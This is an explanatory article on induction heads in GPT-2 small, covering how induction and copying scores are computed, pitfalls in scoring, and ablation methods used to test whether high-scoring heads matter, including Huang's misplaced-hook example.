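# Induction-head scores in GPT-2 small: locating circuits, and what a single head's score can show

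## Attention heads, induction and GPT-2 small

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It continues patterns already present in a text. When the current word has appeared before, the head finds the word that followed it and makes the model more likely to predict that word again. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named these heads and explained how they operate in very small models. The paper belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network.

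GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 144 attention heads, and a few lines of code can score all of them for induction. Researchers often start with these scores when they want to find the parts of the model behind some behaviour. It is harder to work out what they can learn from a head's high score about why the model predicts what it does.

### The model

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, introduced GPT-2 in 2019. They trained it in four sizes to predict the next token, using text from about 8 million web pages gathered from links that Reddit users had rated well. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries in GPT-2. A token usually includes the space before a word, so "Hello" at the start of a text and " Hello" in mid-sentence are different tokens, as Hugging Face's *GPT-2*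 documentation shows. This matters for induction because two copies of a name that look identical on the page may be different tokens.

GPT-2 small is the smallest of the four GPT-2 models. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. L5H5 means layer 5, head 5, counting both from 0. The model can take in up to 1,024 tokens at once. The original paper lists it at 117 million parameters, but OpenAI later corrected the count to 124 million.

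GPT-2 small is popular in circuit research largely because it is convenient. OpenAI made the weights public, so anyone can inspect the model. It is small enough to run without special hardware. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, the guide to TransformerLens, a free library for circuit research, loads the model on an ordinary processor, records its internal values and edits them mid-run. The model has only 144 heads, so a researcher can test each one in turn. It also has MLPs, as large language models do, unlike the attention-only toy models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed. Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, showed about 10.1 million downloads in one month of 2026, though presumably few were for interpretability.

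GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 197,000 weights each, which is roughly 28 million of the model's 124 million. The MLPs have twice as many weights as the heads, and an explanation that mentions only heads leaves them out.

### The residual stream

At every token position the model maintains a running vector of 768 numbers, the residual stream. It starts as the sum of two vectors, one for the token and one for its position. GPT-2 learned both kinds during training, including a separate vector for each of the 1,024 positions. Every head and every MLP reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. Leaving aside some constant terms, the stream at the end of the last layer is therefore

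$$x^{\text{final}} = \text{token embedding} + \text{position embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}.$$

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers interact only through it. A head's output stays in the stream unless a later component writes something that cancels it. Each head works with only 64 dimensions at a time, so two heads can use different parts of the 768-dimensional space and barely affect each other.

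Because the final vector is a sum, it makes sense to ask how much one head contributed. This is harder to answer than the formula suggests, because later components take an earlier head's output as input, so removing its term also changes other terms.

### One head, step by step

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ when the head reads it. (GPT-2 first rescales the vector, a step called layer normalization. The formulas here omit it, along with the constant terms.) The head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each of 64 numbers:

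$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j.$$

The query describes what the current position $i$ is looking for, and the key describes what an earlier position $j$ has to match against. Their dot product, divided by $\sqrt{64} = 8$, gives a score for that pair of positions:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{8}.$$

A softmax then turns the scores into an attention pattern. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights from position $i$ are positive and add up to 1:

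$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The sum covers only the current position and earlier ones, because GPT-2 cannot look ahead. Finally, the head averages the values using these weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix, which brings it back to 768 numbers:

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j.$$

The head adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Substituting the definitions of the query, key and value shows that the four matrices only ever act in two pairs:

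$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}\,(W_Q^{\top} W_K)\,x_j}{8}, \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\,x_j.$$

The QK circuit, $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, determines what it writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues write the whole head as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V) \cdot x$, where $A$ mixes information across positions and $W_O W_V$ acts on the vector at each position separately.

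A head's attention pattern shows which token it reads from, but not what it does with that token. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found heads in GPT-2 small that attend strongly to a name and then make the model less likely to predict that name. Any score that uses only attention, as the usual induction score does, therefore tests a head's QK half but not its OV half.

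### The induction rule

After the unfinished sentence "When Michael Jordan met James Brown, Michael", a natural next token is " Jordan". An induction head predicts this token using a rule that researchers write as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. If the current token is A and an earlier A was followed by B, the head predicts B. Here A is " Michael" and B is " Jordan".

The rule is the same whatever A and B are. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, stress that induction heads also work on sequences of random tokens and do not look up a stored table of word pairs. Random tokens are a better test than the sentence above, because GPT-2 small was trained on web text and may well have learned that " Jordan" often follows " Michael". If so, it could finish the sentence correctly without induction.

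The induction rule can also give the wrong answer. Olsson and colleagues followed one model's predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where " Mrs" comes before " Dursley" twice and then for the first time before " Potter". The model got worse at predicting that " Potter" during the part of training when its induction heads formed. When the current token has no earlier copy, the heads in Elhage and colleagues' small models attend to the first token of the text and write almost nothing.

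### Why one layer is not enough

To follow the rule, the head at the second " Michael" has to attend to " Jordan" *because* " Michael" came just before it. A head in the first layer cannot do this, because the residual stream at " Jordan" then holds only the embeddings of " Jordan" and its position. The head computes the key from that vector alone, so the key contains no information about the previous token.

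Swapping the two first names makes the problem plain:

- "When Michael Jordan met James Brown, Michael"
- "When James Jordan met Michael Brown, Michael"

Induction calls for " Jordan" in the first sentence and " Brown" in the second. But both sentences end with the same token, and each of these two tokens is at the same position in both. The head therefore gives each token the same score in both sentences, so it cannot prefer " Jordan" in the first and " Brown" in the second.

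This rules out a single head, but a whole layer might still manage by pooling many heads. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) worked out how large such a layer would have to be. Suppose Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob wants to know the bit at one position. If only Alice can send a message, and she does not know which position Bob wants, her message needs at least $k$ bits. Sanford and colleagues turn this into an induction problem by putting a slot before each of Alice's bits. Bob writes a question mark in the slot before the bit he wants and a zero in all the others, then adds another question mark at the end. The correct induction answer at the final question mark is the bit Bob wants.

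In a one-layer model, each token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. Alice can therefore add up her tokens' share of each head's softmax and send Bob only the totals. The message's length is proportional to $hmp$, where $h$ is the number of heads, $m$ the width and $p$ the number of bits of precision. The message must carry $k$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to the input length. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and a fixed width are enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the input length.

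A one-layer model can therefore do induction only if it is very large relative to the length of the text it reads. The theorem does not rule out a single layer of GPT-2 small's size, because 12 heads, a width of 768 and 16-bit numbers multiply to about 147,000, compared with a context of 1,024 tokens. Training experiments give better evidence at that scale. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in their one-layer models. They then changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, which supplies the information that the swapped sentences show to be missing. With this change, one-layer models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, as deeper models already were.

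Ordinary transformers get the missing information from a second head, a previous-token head in an earlier layer. It copies information about each token into the next position, so the residual stream at " Jordan" also contains information about the preceding " Michael". When " Michael" appears again, the induction head, in a later layer, matches it to that information, attends to " Jordan" and makes the model more likely to predict " Jordan" next.

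### Circuits, logits and the logit difference

The two heads and the connection between them form a small circuit. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and whose edges are the connections between them, and they define a circuit as a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour. Some earlier work defined the nodes more finely, as meaningful directions in the model's internal space, so two papers that report "the circuit" for a task may mean different kinds of object.

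To decide whether a component is responsible for anything, a researcher needs a number for the behaviour. After the last layer, GPT-2 small normalizes the residual stream and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one raw score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. A softmax turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities. The log-probability of a token $t$ is

$$\log p(t) = \ell_t - \log \sum_{u} e^{\ell_u},$$

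and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the log-probability of the token that actually comes next.

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, for instance " Jordan" minus " Brown". The long sum in the formula is the same for both tokens and cancels, which leaves

$$\ell_B - \ell_C = \log \frac{p(B)}{p(C)}.$$

In a TransformerLens example, John and Mary have gone to a shop together and the prompt ends at "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The logit of " John" is 4.276 higher than that of " Mary", which makes " John" about 72 times as probable. If John gives the milk instead, the logit of " John" is 2.738 lower than that of " Mary", and " Mary" is about 15 times as probable. Changing that one name shifts the difference between the two logits by about 7, which is a wide range for measuring what each component adds.

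Researchers like the logit difference partly because they can divide it among the heads. The final residual stream vector is a sum of the components' outputs, and if the scale of the last normalization is held fixed, the logit difference is also a sum. Each head contributes a positive or negative amount to it.

The drawback is that the logit difference leaves out every token except the two names. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 John-and-Mary prompts and found a mean difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, and about half of the probability went to tokens that were neither name. A head could therefore move probability between the two names and the rest of the vocabulary, changing what GPT-2 small writes next, while barely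 changing the logit difference.

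## Scoring every head for induction

The induction score is a head's average attention to the token that the induction rule specifies. Researchers measure it on text built from random tokens, so that this token is easy to locate and only repetition makes it a good guess for what comes next.

### From random tokens to a score

The test input is a block of $N$ random tokens followed by the same block again. In the main TransformerLens notebook, Neel Nanda first confirms that GPT-2 small can use the repetition. With blocks of 50 tokens, the model predicts tokens very poorly in the first copy and very well in the second.

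The same run produces the attention patterns of all 144 heads. The token at position $j$ in the first copy appears again at position $N+j$, and the token that first followed it is at $j+1$. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write the score as the average attention from position $N+j$ back to position $j+1$:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j=1}^{N-1} A_{N+j,\,j+1}.$$

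The sum stops at $j = N-1$ because the last token of the first copy has nothing after it within that copy. Researchers usually average the result over several random sequences, and the notebook uses ten. In *Induction Mosaic*, Nanda computed the same quantity for every head in about 40 open models.

A block of four tokens is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose the input is " lamp seven coat river lamp seven coat river", with one token per word. The score uses three entries of the attention pattern, which the table gives for an invented head and for a head that attends equally to every position it can attend to.

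| Current position | Current token | Position read | Token there | Invented head | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | lamp | 2 | seven | 0.9 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | seven | 3 | coat | 0.8 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | coat | 4 | river | 0.7 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| Mean | | | | 0.80 | 0.170 |

With such a short block, even attention already earns 0.17. With $N = 50$ it earns

$$\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=51}^{99} \frac{1}{i} \approx 0.014,$$

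and each doubling of the block roughly halves that figure. A score of 0.8 on 50-token blocks is therefore nearly 60 times the level for even attention. Real heads can go higher. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives 0.94 for the strongest induction head in Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 208 heads.

### Reading the right diagonal

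If the attention pattern is drawn as a grid, with a row for each current position and a column for each position it can attend to, the entries in the formula form a diagonal stripe $N-1$ places back. Duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier copy of the current token, produce the adjacent stripe, $N$ places back. Code that mistakenly uses $N$ instead of $N-1$ will therefore rank heads by duplicate-token attention rather than induction.

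Some published descriptions of the score contain errors like this one, so it is safer to copy the formula than the prose. In their methods section, Olsson and colleagues describe attention to the tokens that *preceded* the earlier copy, which would be $N+1$ places back. Elsewhere they correctly say that the head attends to the token induction would predict next. Their original definition, "tokens that were preceded by the current token", was also right, but a correction in September 2022 reversed it. Variengien's *Some common confusion about induction heads* describes the score as attention to the earlier copy itself, which is the duplicate-token stripe.

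The notebook also has a smaller error. Its code averages the entire diagonal 49 places back, which has 51 entries instead of 49. One of the two extra entries belongs in the average, because the last token's first occurrence was followed by the opening token of the second copy. The other is the attention from the end of the first copy to the very first token, where there is nothing to match. Heads often attend to the first token when they have nothing to match, and a head that always does so scores about 0.02 when it should score 0. That is more than a head would score by spreading its attention evenly, but far too little to affect the top of the ranking.

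### What the head writes

The induction score tests only the QK half of a head, so Olsson and colleagues require two properties of an induction head. It must attend to the right token, which they call prefix matching, and its output must raise that token's logit, which they call copying.

They measure copying on a different input, 25 random tokens with no repeated block. At each position they take the head's output $h$ and multiply it by the model's final matrix $W_U$, which gives the head's direct effect on every logit, leaving out anything later layers do with it. They subtract the mean effect and set negative values to zero:

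$$\ell = W_U h, \qquad u_t = \max(0,\ \ell_t - \bar{\ell}).$$

They then compare the amount by which the head raises the token it attends to with the amount by which it raises all the tokens in the sample. By their account this ratio, $r$, runs from 0, when the head raises only other tokens, to 0.5, when it raises only the attended one. Stretching it to run from $-1$ to $1$ gives

$$\text{copying score} = 4r - 1.$$

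Neither a high copying score nor a high induction score is enough to identify an induction head. Some heads copy whatever they attend to, but what they attend to doesn't depend on repetition in the text. Olsson and colleagues found such heads in one-layer models, where induction heads did not form.

Across Olsson and colleagues' models, heads with positive prefix-matching scores were more likely to have positive copying scores, and the link was strongest among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. This partly justifies the common practice of reporting only the prefix-matching score, at least for the top few heads, but any individual head could be an exception. The two tests also use different inputs, so a head that passes both may still not copy the right token when it finds a match.

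### Checking the scores against the weights

Both scores come from running a model on unusual text, so they could in principle reflect the text more than the head. Olsson and colleagues checked the scores against quantities they calculated mostly from the model's weights.

For copying, the relevant matrix is $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ turns tokens into their embeddings. Each entry gives the effect of attending to one token on the logit of another, and the diagonal entries give the effect of attending to a token on its own logit. A head that copies should have large positive numbers on the diagonal. The diagonal adds up to the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_k$, so one way to summarize it is

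$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|},$$

which is 1 if all the eigenvalues are positive and $-1$ if they are all negative. The copying score correlated well with this ratio.

Prefix matching is harder to find in the weights, because an induction head needs information that an earlier head has moved. Olsson and colleagues gave each earlier head $k$ a weight $p_k$, equal to its average attention to the previous token on a sample text. They then added up the matching that each of these heads makes possible:

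$$W = \sum_k p_k\, W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_{OV}^{(k)} W_E.$$

Each entry of $W$ measures how strongly the current token pulls attention towards positions right after a particular token. On the diagonal, the two tokens are the same, which is the match that induction requires. The sum of the diagonal also correlated well with the prefix-matching score.

These checks are good evidence that the scores measure something built into the heads, but they come from small attention-only models. GPT-2 small has MLPs and many more routes by which an early layer can affect a later head. Eigenvalues are much harder to interpret in such models, which is partly why Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour.

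In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) looked for the training examples that make an induction head form in Pythia, a family of open language models. They estimated how much each example would raise a probe, a number that measures how well a head performs induction. Their main probe measured the whole head, both attending and copying, by adding up its direct contribution to the logit of the correct next token on repeated random blocks. They then trained models with extra copies of the top-ranked examples.

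When Chen and colleagues replaced this probe with one based on attention alone, the examples they selected contributed less to the induction head's formation. They mostly tracked that formation with the prefix-matching score, which is also based on attention, so the attention-only probe seems to have done worse even on an attention-based measure. This result concerns tracing training data and bears only indirectly on picking heads out of a finished model. Another of their results is reassuring for that purpose. In a model with 14 million parameters, one head's prefix-matching score followed the same course during training as the drop in the correct token's logit when they removed the head.

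*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) keeps attention-based and causal scores separate, plotting both over the training of two models with about 7 billion parameters each.

### The top heads in GPT-2 small

L5H5 is the standard example of an induction head in GPT-2 small. In the TransformerLens notebook it "scores extremely highly", and its attention pattern on a shorter sequence clearly shows the stripe. The notebook displays the scores of all 144 heads as a colored grid without printing their values, but readers can get them by running its code and printing the array.

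*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses TransformerLens scores to label six induction heads in the model:

- **Layer 5:** L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5
- **Layer 6:** L6H9
- **Layer 7:** L7H2 and L7H10

The list doesn't include the heads' scores. All six heads are near the middle of the model's 12 layers. This fits Tom Lieberum's findings in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. Using both the attention and the logit criterion, Lieberum found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onward in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, an open model of similar design.

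The list of six leaves out two heads that pass both halves of the behavioural test, prefix matching and copying. Variengien points out that L5H5, L6H9, L9H6 and L9H9 are all in the top 10% of GPT-2 small's heads on both measures. L9H6 and L9H9 are missing from the list because the 2026 paper gives each head only one label, and it classes these two as name movers, after the job they do in another task.

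### Choices that change the score

Each of these groups uses a slightly different method. The last column of the table shows the score a head would get if it spread its attention evenly, calculated from the formula above.

| Source | Tokens in block | Copies | Where the tokens come from | Even attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 8 to 20 | 2 | the model's vocabulary | 0.05 on average |
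| Olsson and colleagues | 25 | 4 | vocabulary minus the most and least common | different scale |
| TransformerLens | 50 | 2 | token numbers 1,000 to 9,999 | 0.014 |
| Wang and colleagues | 100 | 2 | the whole vocabulary | 0.007 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 | 2 | common tokens | 0.0007 |

**Block length.** A longer block makes it harder for a head to get a high score by accident, because there are more wrong tokens it could attend to. GPT-2 small's 1,024 positions limit blocks to 512 tokens, so Bajaj and colleagues' version would not fit. With $N = 2$, the correct token is one place back, so a previous-token head would get a perfect score. Any fixed block length has the same problem, since it cannot distinguish a head that finds the match from one that always attends a fixed distance back. A head that always attends exactly 49 tokens back seems unlikely, but varying the block length from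 sequence to sequence, as Chen and colleagues do, is enough to rule it out. Another option is to measure the same diagonal on random text with no repetition, where an induction head's score should collapse.

Olsson and colleagues' version uses four copies, so a token in the last copy has three earlier occurrences and three correct positions to attend to. A head can split its attention among them, so the scores are not comparable with those from two copies.

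Tokens drawn at random from GPT-2's whole vocabulary include a few oddities, such as " RandomRedditor" and various control characters, which the model may treat strangely. The notebook's range avoids most of these because GPT-2's lower token numbers tend to go to more common pieces of text. But a smaller pool makes accidental repeats more likely. About one in eight of the notebook's 50-token blocks contains some token twice, which gives an induction head two reasonable places to attend. Very common tokens can also cause a problem, because some of them follow each other so often in ordinary text that the model could predict the pair without using the repetition.

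**Start token.** Olsson and colleagues put a start-of-sequence token before the repeated blocks. They report that without one, some heads that matched prefixes on real text got anomalously low scores on the test sequences. Although GPT-2 was not trained with such a token before every input, TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* recommends adding one to make behaviour more stable, because the model treats the first token oddly. The main notebook omits it when scoring heads. Adding the token shifts both copies by one position, so the distance of $N-1$ does not change.

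**Threshold.** Olsson and colleagues found a continuum of scores with a clear group at the top, so any threshold is partly a matter of judgment. What counts as high also depends on the scoring method. On 50-token blocks, a score of 0.1 is about seven times the level for even attention. In Chen and colleagues' work, which uses shorter blocks, 0.1 is the noise level early in training. A threshold from another paper is therefore useful only with that paper's scoring method. Taking the top 10% of heads avoids this problem, but it always returns 14 heads in GPT-2 small, however many do induction.

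**Natural text.** *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) scores the 192 heads of another model on 50 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and finds five induction heads, all in one layer. Stories are closer than random tokens to what a model normally processes. But a 64-token passage contains few repetitions, and many of those are of words like "the", which are followed by a different word each time. When a phrase does recur, the head may attend to the right word because of that word's meaning or grammar. A natural-text score is therefore better for measuring how often a head's attention fits the induction rule than for showing that repetition is the cause. The two kinds of score can also differ widely. Gemma-2-2B's strongest induction head, the one that scores 0.94, is almost inactive on ordinary text.

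### A score that does not test induction

One public replication on GPT-2 small had problems with this first step. Its author averaged each head's attention over the positions two to ten back, then raised the score if the attention looked diagonal and lowered it if the head attended strongly to the previous token. On 25 short texts, 78 of the 144 heads passed a threshold of 0.3, and the author called them induction heads.

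The window doesn't depend on where the earlier copy is. In the " lamp seven coat river" example, an induction head at position 7 attends to position 4, while an idle head attends to the first token, at position 1. The window covers positions 1 to 5, so both heads get the same basic score. The bonus for a diagonal pattern may raise the induction head's score above the idle head's, but the idle head still keeps its basic score. On the standard test with 50-token blocks, the correct token is 49 places back, outside the window, so a perfect induction head would get zero.

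Five of the 25 texts contained no repetition, and the author included them as controls. A working induction score should be close to zero on these five texts and high on the others, but the author averaged the scores across all 25.

The result still looked plausible because the expected heads, L5H5, L5H1, L7H2 and L6H9, had the four highest scores. But they barely stood out, as the highest score was 0.385 and the median was 0.306. The expected ranking was not enough to show that the score measured induction.

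Testing a scoring formula on made-up attention patterns before using it on a model is a quick safeguard. For $N = 50$, the standard score is 1 for perfect induction and 0.014 for attention spread evenly. It is 0 for a head that always attends to the previous token, to the earlier copy of the current token, or to the start of the text. The window score would have failed this test.

### Two definitions of an induction head

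Even a well-designed score doesn't show how a head finds the right token. Variengien argues that researchers often miss this because the term "induction head" has two definitions. The behavioural definition, used by Olsson and colleagues, is a head that matches prefixes and copies on repeated random tokens. The mechanistic definition is the pairing of a previous-token head with a later head, which Elhage and colleagues worked out in two-layer models.

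A head that works by the two-head mechanism will also behave like an induction head, but other arrangements can produce the same attention. An earlier head might gather information from further back than the previous token, so that the induction head matches two or three tokens instead of one. Variengien also mentions a route through positions, in which one head finds the earlier copy of the current token and brings back its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. This route needs no previous-token head, and GPT-2 small's position vectors make it at least conceivable in that model. All these arrangements could earn the same high score on repeated random tokens.

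The simple mechanism is incomplete even in two-layer attention-only models, where researchers understand it best. In another comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described experiments that replaced the attention of heads in these models with idealized versions and measured how much of the damage from removing a head each replacement undid. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact one-token matches, and to the first token otherwise, recovered only about 65%. Allowing two-token matches added another 10 percentage points, which leaves about a quarter unexplained.

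Testing on random tokens also hides anything else a head does. Variengien suspects that some heads process ordinary text in complicated ways and fall back on induction when the input contains no other useful pattern. If so, a high score for one of these heads reflects only its fallback behavior.

A low score should be interpreted with the same caution. In a reply below the essay, Variengien describes replacing the distant context that individual heads of GPT-2 small received with unrelated text, and measuring how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on distant context despite low induction scores, and it was unclear what they were doing. They may have been using another kind of information, or doing a form of induction that random tokens do not bring out.

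## Removing high-scoring heads to see whether they matter

L5H5 attends to the right token on repeated text, but GPT-2 small might predict that token just as well without the head. After scoring a head, researchers therefore usually ablate it, replacing its output with something else, and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, however, the heads whose removal most harmed a copying task were not the known induction heads. In another, removing the top induction head did not harm copying at all.

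### What to put in the head's place

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. It is the easiest method, and both of those experiments used it. It treats zero as the absence of a signal, but a head's output usually has a constant part that later layers adapted to during training, and zeroing the head removes that part too. Without it, later layers receive input unlike any they received in training, which may cause some of the damage. This may matter less for induction heads than for others, because in small models their output is normally close to zero when there is no match.

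Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over many inputs. This removes only the part of the output that varies between inputs, so the inputs must vary in the information being tested. If " Jordan" is the correct answer to every prompt, the average output still favors " Jordan" and the ablation removes very little.

Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another input, chosen at random. The replacement is always something the head produces, but it contains information about the wrong text. If the other input is also a repeated random sequence, the replacement might raise the logit of " table" where the answer should be " seven". The ablation would then remove the head's contribution to the right answer and also make a wrong answer more likely.

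Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these two kinds of damage deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information the head supplied, which is what researchers want to measure. Spoofing is the harm done by whatever they put in its place. To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson search for the single constant vector $a^*$ that does the least damage. If $g(a)$ is the average loss when the constant $a$ replaces the head's output, then any replacement $A$ chosen without looking at the input satisfies

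$$\mathbb{E}[g(A)] \ \ge\ \min_a g(a) = g(a^*),$$

because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose the replacement this way, so any damage they do beyond $g(a^*)$ is spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using prompts like the John-and-Mary sentences. They also tried counterfactual ablation, which replaces the head's output with its output on a matched prompt with different names. The table covers heads and MLPs.

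| Method | Replacement | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's (median) | Agreement with the counterfactual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | zeros | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | output on a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | output on a matched prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | least damaging constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, then, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation was spoofing. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from the counterfactual method, so it does not inflate every effect by the same factor. Optimal ablation requires fitting a separate constant for every component and task. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, still adopted it, initializing each constant at the mean.

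### Full and pattern-preserving ablation

A head can affect a prediction directly, by adding to the logits, or indirectly, by changing what later components write or where later heads attend. A full ablation removes all of these effects. Olsson and colleagues instead reported pattern-preserving ablations, which remove the head's output but keep its effect on where later heads attend, by making every later head use the attention pattern it had in the intact model.

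Fixing the attention patterns makes ablation results easier to interpret in attention-only models, because each head's action is then linear and the ablation subtracts from the logits every term that involves the removed head. GPT-2 small also has MLPs, which are not linear, and Olsson and colleagues give two examples of how ablation can mislead in models with MLPs. Removing a head might shift an MLP's usual input and disrupt its neurons, even if the head had no real part in the task. Or an MLP might use two heads but work reasonably well with either one.

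The choice between the two ablations matters for a previous-token head, which helps with induction by changing where the induction head attends. A pattern-preserving ablation leaves that contribution intact, so the previous-token head would look useless for induction even if it were essential. A full ablation would reveal its importance.

Researchers can also block only a head's induction attention pattern instead of zeroing the whole head. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) compares these two interventions on the top-scoring heads of two larger models. Blocking the pattern is a closer test of induction because it leaves anything else those heads do intact.

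### A hook in the wrong place

To ablate a head, a programmer usually attaches a hook, a function that changes values as they pass through the model. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found that an existing piece of ablation code had its hook in the wrong place.

In each layer of GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads produces 64 numbers, and the code joins them into one vector of 768. It then multiplies this vector by a single matrix, which contains all 12 heads' $W_O$ matrices, to get the layer's attention output, which also has 768 numbers. The first 64 numbers belong to head 0 before the multiplication, but afterwards every number is a mixture of all 12 heads. The faulty code zeroed 64 numbers after the multiplication, and it ran without an error because the two vectors are the same length.

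Two heads with one number each are enough to show the difference. Let head 0 produce $a$ and head 1 produce $b$, and suppose the matrix turns them into

$$(a + 2b,\ \ 3a + 4b).$$

Removing head 0 means setting $a$ to zero before the multiplication, which gives $(2b,\ 4b)$. Setting the first number to zero after the multiplication instead gives $(0,\ 3a+4b)$, which keeps the $3a$ from head 0 and loses the $2b$ from head 1.

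Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, so the faulty version's results barely predicted the correct version's. None of the five heads whose removal did the most damage under one version were among the top five under the other. The result was similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads, where the correlation was 0.001.

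This mistake can still produce a plausible ranking, but testing the hook directly exposes it. Huang's code checks that the hook zeroes the chosen head's 64 numbers before the multiplication and leaves the other 704 unchanged, and that removing the hook restores the original predictions.

### Accuracy at the floor and the ceiling

Huang's main task is a short version of induction. Each prompt has four different common words, a full stop, and the first three words again. The right answer is the fourth word, so after " lamp seven coat river. lamp seven coat", the model should predict " river". For comparison, Huang used addition problems with numbers from 1 to 20. There were 200 prompts of each kind.

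GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right and none of the addition problems. Accuracy is a poor measure of ablation damage on both tasks, because on addition it is already zero, and on copying it falls only if the ablation does enough damage to make another token more probable than the right one.

Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The intact model averaged $-0.83$ nats on copying, which corresponds to a probability of about 44%. If an ablation lowers this average by 0.41 nats, the probability falls by a third, to about 29%, but " river" could easily still be the most probable token, leaving accuracy unchanged. On addition the average was $-7.44$ nats, or roughly 0.06%, which can still go up or down.

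### Held-out prompts and matched controls

If the measured effects of removing 144 heads are all slightly noisy, the five largest will tend to be overestimates, because chance helped put them at the top. Huang therefore chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage on 100 copying prompts and measured their effects again on the other 100. The rankings of all 144 heads on the two halves had a correlation of 0.974, so chance had little effect on them.

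Removing one of the chosen heads raised the loss on the held-out prompts by an average of 0.412 nats. Huang compared this increase with two sets of controls, each consisting of 1,000 random draws of five heads.

| Heads removed, one at a time | Mean damage (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% confidence interval) |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
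| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

The same-layer draws are a matched control, needed because removing heads from some layers may do more damage than removing heads from others, whatever the heads' function. Removing the chosen five heads did more damage than removing any of the 1,000 random draws, which gives $p = 0.001$, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws. The matched control also gave $p = 0.001$.

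However, this test was easy to pass, because Huang had picked the heads whose removal did the most damage, and the ranking barely changed on new prompts. Removing them was almost certain to do more damage than removing five random heads. The result shows that some heads reliably matter much more than others. A matched control is more informative when researchers choose the heads for another reason, such as a high induction score, because removing those heads won't necessarily do more damage than removing the controls.

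Huang also ran a harder test, of whether the five heads matter specifically for copying. If they do, removing them should hurt copying more than addition. It did, by 0.139 nats, but random sets of heads showed a difference that large often enough that $p$ was 0.078. Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. Removing the heads still hurt copying, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and $p$ rose to 0.274, so the rerun did not support the claim that the damage was specific to copying.

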